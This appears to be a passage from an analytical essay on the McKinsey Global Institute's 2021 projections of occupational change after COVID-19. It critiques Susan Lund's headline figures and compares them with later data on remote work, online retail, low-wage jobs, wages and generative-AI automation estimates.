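MGI's earlier studies examined what machines could do. The pandemic led the team to study how close people come to each other at work. They rated more than 800 occupations on five characteristics: physical closeness to customers or colleagues, how often workers deal with other people, whether those people are strangers, whether the work is indoors, and whether it requires being on site. The ratings were based mostly on O*NET, a US government database of occupations. An occupation's proximity score is the average of its five ratings.

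The team then sorted the occupations into ten "work arenas", which cut across industries. For example, a hospital's nurses fall under medical care and its administrators under computer-based office work. MGI expected the largest lasting changes in four arenas.

| Work arena | Workers in the eight countries | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor production and warehousing | over 350 million | more robots |
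| Computer-based office work | 300 million | more work from home, fewer clerical jobs |
| On-site customer interaction, as in shops and banks | 150 million | online shopping, self-checkout |
| Leisure and travel, including restaurants and hotels | over 60 million | less business travel, fewer office lunches |

The proximity score explains the disruption of 2020 better than it explains the projections for 2030. Nurses work at least as close to people as waiters do, but MGI expected little lasting change in medical care because of the nature of the work. The 2030 projections depend more on three trends that COVID-19 accelerated.

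One change was remote work. MGI reviewed its list of work activities again to judge which ones people could do at home without becoming less productive. Teachers can teach young children online, for instance, but the children learn less. MGI concluded that 20 to 25 percent of workers in rich countries could work from home three to five days a week, four to five times the share before the pandemic. City-center restaurants and shops would then lose customers. Lund also expected video meetings to replace about a fifth of business travel for good, which would reduce demand for hotels and flights.

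The second trend was online commerce, whose share of sales grew two to five times faster in 2020 than before. The third was automation, which two-thirds of the 800 executives in a McKinsey survey planned to use more.

Much of the evidence that these trends would last came from people's stated plans. In an April 2020 survey that Lund cited, three-quarters of consumers who had tried a digital service for the first time said they would keep using it. They answered while many shops and restaurants were closed, when it was hard to know what they would do after these reopened. MGI acknowledged that its results depended on how far the trends persisted.

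### What "25 percent more" means

MGI estimated that more than 100 million people in the eight countries might have to change occupation by 2030, including about 17 million in the United States. The total was 12 percent higher than it would have been without the pandemic. COVID-19 therefore accounted for roughly 11 million of these moves, and MGI would have expected the other 95 million or so anyway.

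A larger figure received more attention. McKinsey's podcast *The workforce of the future*, with Lund and her co-author Sven Smit, opens with the claim that the number of people who might have to change occupation was as much as a quarter higher than "previously estimated." The increase applies only to the six rich countries, and the figure is uncertain even for them, because the report's executive summary gives "as much as 25 percent" in one place and 20 percent in another.

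"Previously estimated" is also misleading, because MGI compared its post-pandemic scenario with a new pre-pandemic scenario rather than with the estimate it published in 2017. The new baseline kept the 2017 midpoint for automation but used newer data on economic growth and the labor force. The published American figures hardly changed, from 16 million in the 2017 midpoint scenario to 17 million in 2021. They cover slightly different periods, but they show that the pandemic did not make the transition Lund had described much larger, although it did change where displaced workers could go.

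### The loss of the "landing pad"

Before the pandemic, people who lost middle-wage factory jobs did not necessarily need new skills to find work. Low-wage jobs kept growing and gave them a "landing pad", as Lund put it in an interview with Capital, an Ethiopian newspaper. A laid-off machine operator could wait tables or work in a shop, though usually for less pay.

In 2021 MGI projected that the share of employment in low-wage occupations might fall by 2030, for the first time. It thought the United States could lose 4.3 million customer service and food service jobs. Lund told McKinsey that people used to move from food service to hotels and then perhaps to retail, but that this would now mean "moving from one declining occupation to another." The growing occupations were in health care, technology, management and transportation, where she expected home deliveries to create jobs.

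Most of these require a large gain in skill. Lund told Capital that displaced workers might have to find jobs one or two wage quintiles (fifths of the workforce, ranked by pay) above their old ones. In rich countries, workers in the lowest wage bracket spend about half their time on physical and manual tasks and 13 to 17 percent on tasks that need higher cognitive skills, such as analysis. In higher-wage jobs, these cognitive tasks take up a third of the time and physical and manual ones only 3 to 5 percent.

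Lund knew such a move would be hard, and called the task "daunting" in McKinsey's *Grabbing hold of the new future of work*, the podcast in which Bill Schaninger doubted that reskilling works. She described a health insurer that had offered to retrain its staff for new positions, many of them elsewhere, and found that people could not or would not move their families. She was still optimistic, and pointed to Generation, a nonprofit that McKinsey helped create, which trains unemployed young people as nursing assistants within weeks.

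Her example shows that displaced workers can still move into other low-wage jobs. Nursing assistants earn low wages in a growing field, so a former waiter who takes the course moves to a similar wage level in health care rather than up two quintiles. The course lets workers leave a declining occupation, but Lund herself said that becoming a registered nurse takes much longer.

MGI's wording also shifts between a smaller share of low-wage jobs and a smaller number of them. The number matters more to a displaced worker who needs a job soon, and it can grow even as the share falls, as long as other jobs grow faster.

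### Who was most exposed

Low-wage service and office jobs disproportionately employ women, young people, ethnic minorities, immigrants and people without degrees, so MGI expected these groups to be hit hardest. Lund told McKinsey that "four times as many" women as men would need to change occupation, which overstates the report's finding.

The full report's ratio of 3.9 for France, Germany and Spain compares only the *increase* in transitions caused by the pandemic. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women would have had to change occupation anyway, and that the pandemic adds 50 men and 195 women. The increase is 3.9 times as large for women, but their total is only 14 percent larger than men's.

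Lund was more careful with Capital, where she tied the ratio to changes caused by COVID-19. She put it at 4.1 and included the United States. She also said that workers aged 15 to 24 faced 4.2 times as many moves as those aged 24 to 55, and that in France, Germany and Spain, workers born outside the European Union faced 1.7 times as many as those born inside it. These figures support her point that the pandemic added most to the burden of people already in a weak position in the labor market, but they do not mean that four out of five people who must change occupation are women.

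### What happened after 2021

Remote work lasted, much as MGI expected. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, found that Americans did 28 percent of their paid workdays at home in mid-2023, about four times the 2019 share. Business travel only partly recovered. Worldwide spending on it passed the 2019 level in 2024, according to the Global Business Travel Association, but prices had risen so much that companies were still buying less travel.

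The prediction about online shopping was less accurate. US Census Bureau figures show that online shopping's share of retail sales jumped from about 11 percent in late 2019 to about 16 percent in the spring of 2020, slipped back when shops reopened, and didn't reach 16 percent for a full year until 2024. The slow rise before the pandemic would have brought it close to that level by then anyway, so much of the acceleration was temporary.

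Low-wage service jobs have not collapsed either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, restaurants and bars regained their pre-pandemic employment in September 2023, and the leisure and hospitality sector as a whole did so in March 2024. Hotel employment was still well below its pre-pandemic level, and retail employment was roughly where it had been in early 2020. Total US employment grew by more than 3 percent over the same four years, so these industries now have a slightly smaller share of all jobs. MGI's projection about shares may therefore come true by 2030 while the number of low-wage service jobs that displaced workers could move into stays about the same.

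Pay moved in the opposite direction from what Lund had feared. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that wages in the United States rose fastest after the pandemic for the lowest-paid workers. This reversed about a third of the growth in the gap between high and low earners since 1980. Employers were short of staff and had to compete for workers, and the biggest gains went to young people without degrees who changed employers, who were among those MGI had considered most at risk.

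MGI's method held relative wages fixed, so it could not have predicted the rise in low-end pay. The rise is some evidence against Lund's fear about such pay, but it came from an unusual shortage of workers, after governments had spent heavily to support household incomes, and it did not last. By 2025 the Atlanta Federal Reserve's wage tracker showed pay growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid. The episode supports the remedy Tyson and Lund put first in 2017, keeping demand strong, because employers who are desperate for staff train people they would otherwise have turned away.

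### MGI's estimates after Lund

MGI revised its numbers again after generative AI arrived. *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023), by Kweilin Ellingrud, Saurabh Sanghvi and colleagues, counted 8.6 million occupational shifts in the United States between 2019 and 2022, 50 percent more than in the previous three years. Most of the workers who moved left food service, in-person sales or office support, the occupations that Lund had expected to shrink. But many left because they could get better jobs, and unemployment in 2022 was below 4 percent. Large numbers of workers can evidently change occupation quickly when other employers want to hire them.

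The study projected another 12 million such moves by 2030. Its midpoint estimate was that automation could take over 29.5 percent of US working hours by then with generative AI, up from 21.5 percent without it. It still projected large losses in low-wage work, including 830,000 retail sales jobs and 630,000 cashier jobs, but only a small decline in food service. It also found that women were 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation, a much smaller gap than Lund's "four times as many" suggests.

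The 2024 study *A new future of work* kept the 2021 view of low-wage jobs. In *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), MGI estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US working hours. Lund is not a named author of any of these three studies, so although they show how her former colleagues developed the method, they aren't evidence that her own position changed.

One problem with Lund's 2021 argument is that she wanted people to move from manual service work into jobs that require more thinking, and AI has since improved most at that kind of work. In 2023 MGI expected generative AI to change how professionals work without eliminating many of their jobs. If that is wrong, some workers may retrain for occupations that are also about to decline, as the falling employment of young software developers suggests. A waiter who becomes an electrician or a nurse runs less of this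 risk than one who becomes a bookkeeper.

### Her public record since McKinsey

Lund appears to have published nothing substantial about AI and jobs since she joined IFC, so her public arguments on the subject date from 2017 to 2021. The World Bank Group has continued to discuss it, but its publications are not evidence of her views. *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets*, a handbook by Graf, Nedayvoda and Smeets (2026), advises investors on matters such as electricity supply and local data. According to the handbook, AI should help small businesses first and support job creation in the longer run.

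The World Bank is less confident than Lund was that there will be enough work. Its *Will AI make or take the next billion jobs* (2026), the page for a podcast episode, warns that 1.2 billion young people will enter the workforce over the next decade, while current projections show only about 400 million jobs for them. Lund had raised a similar concern in 2021, when Capital asked her about Africa, which the report had left out. She said that the pandemic would matter less there than the shift out of farming, and that the challenge would be to create enough good jobs for all the young people starting work. In 2017 she had called the number of jobs the wrong question, but in 2021 she came close to asking it herself about countries with fast-growing populations.
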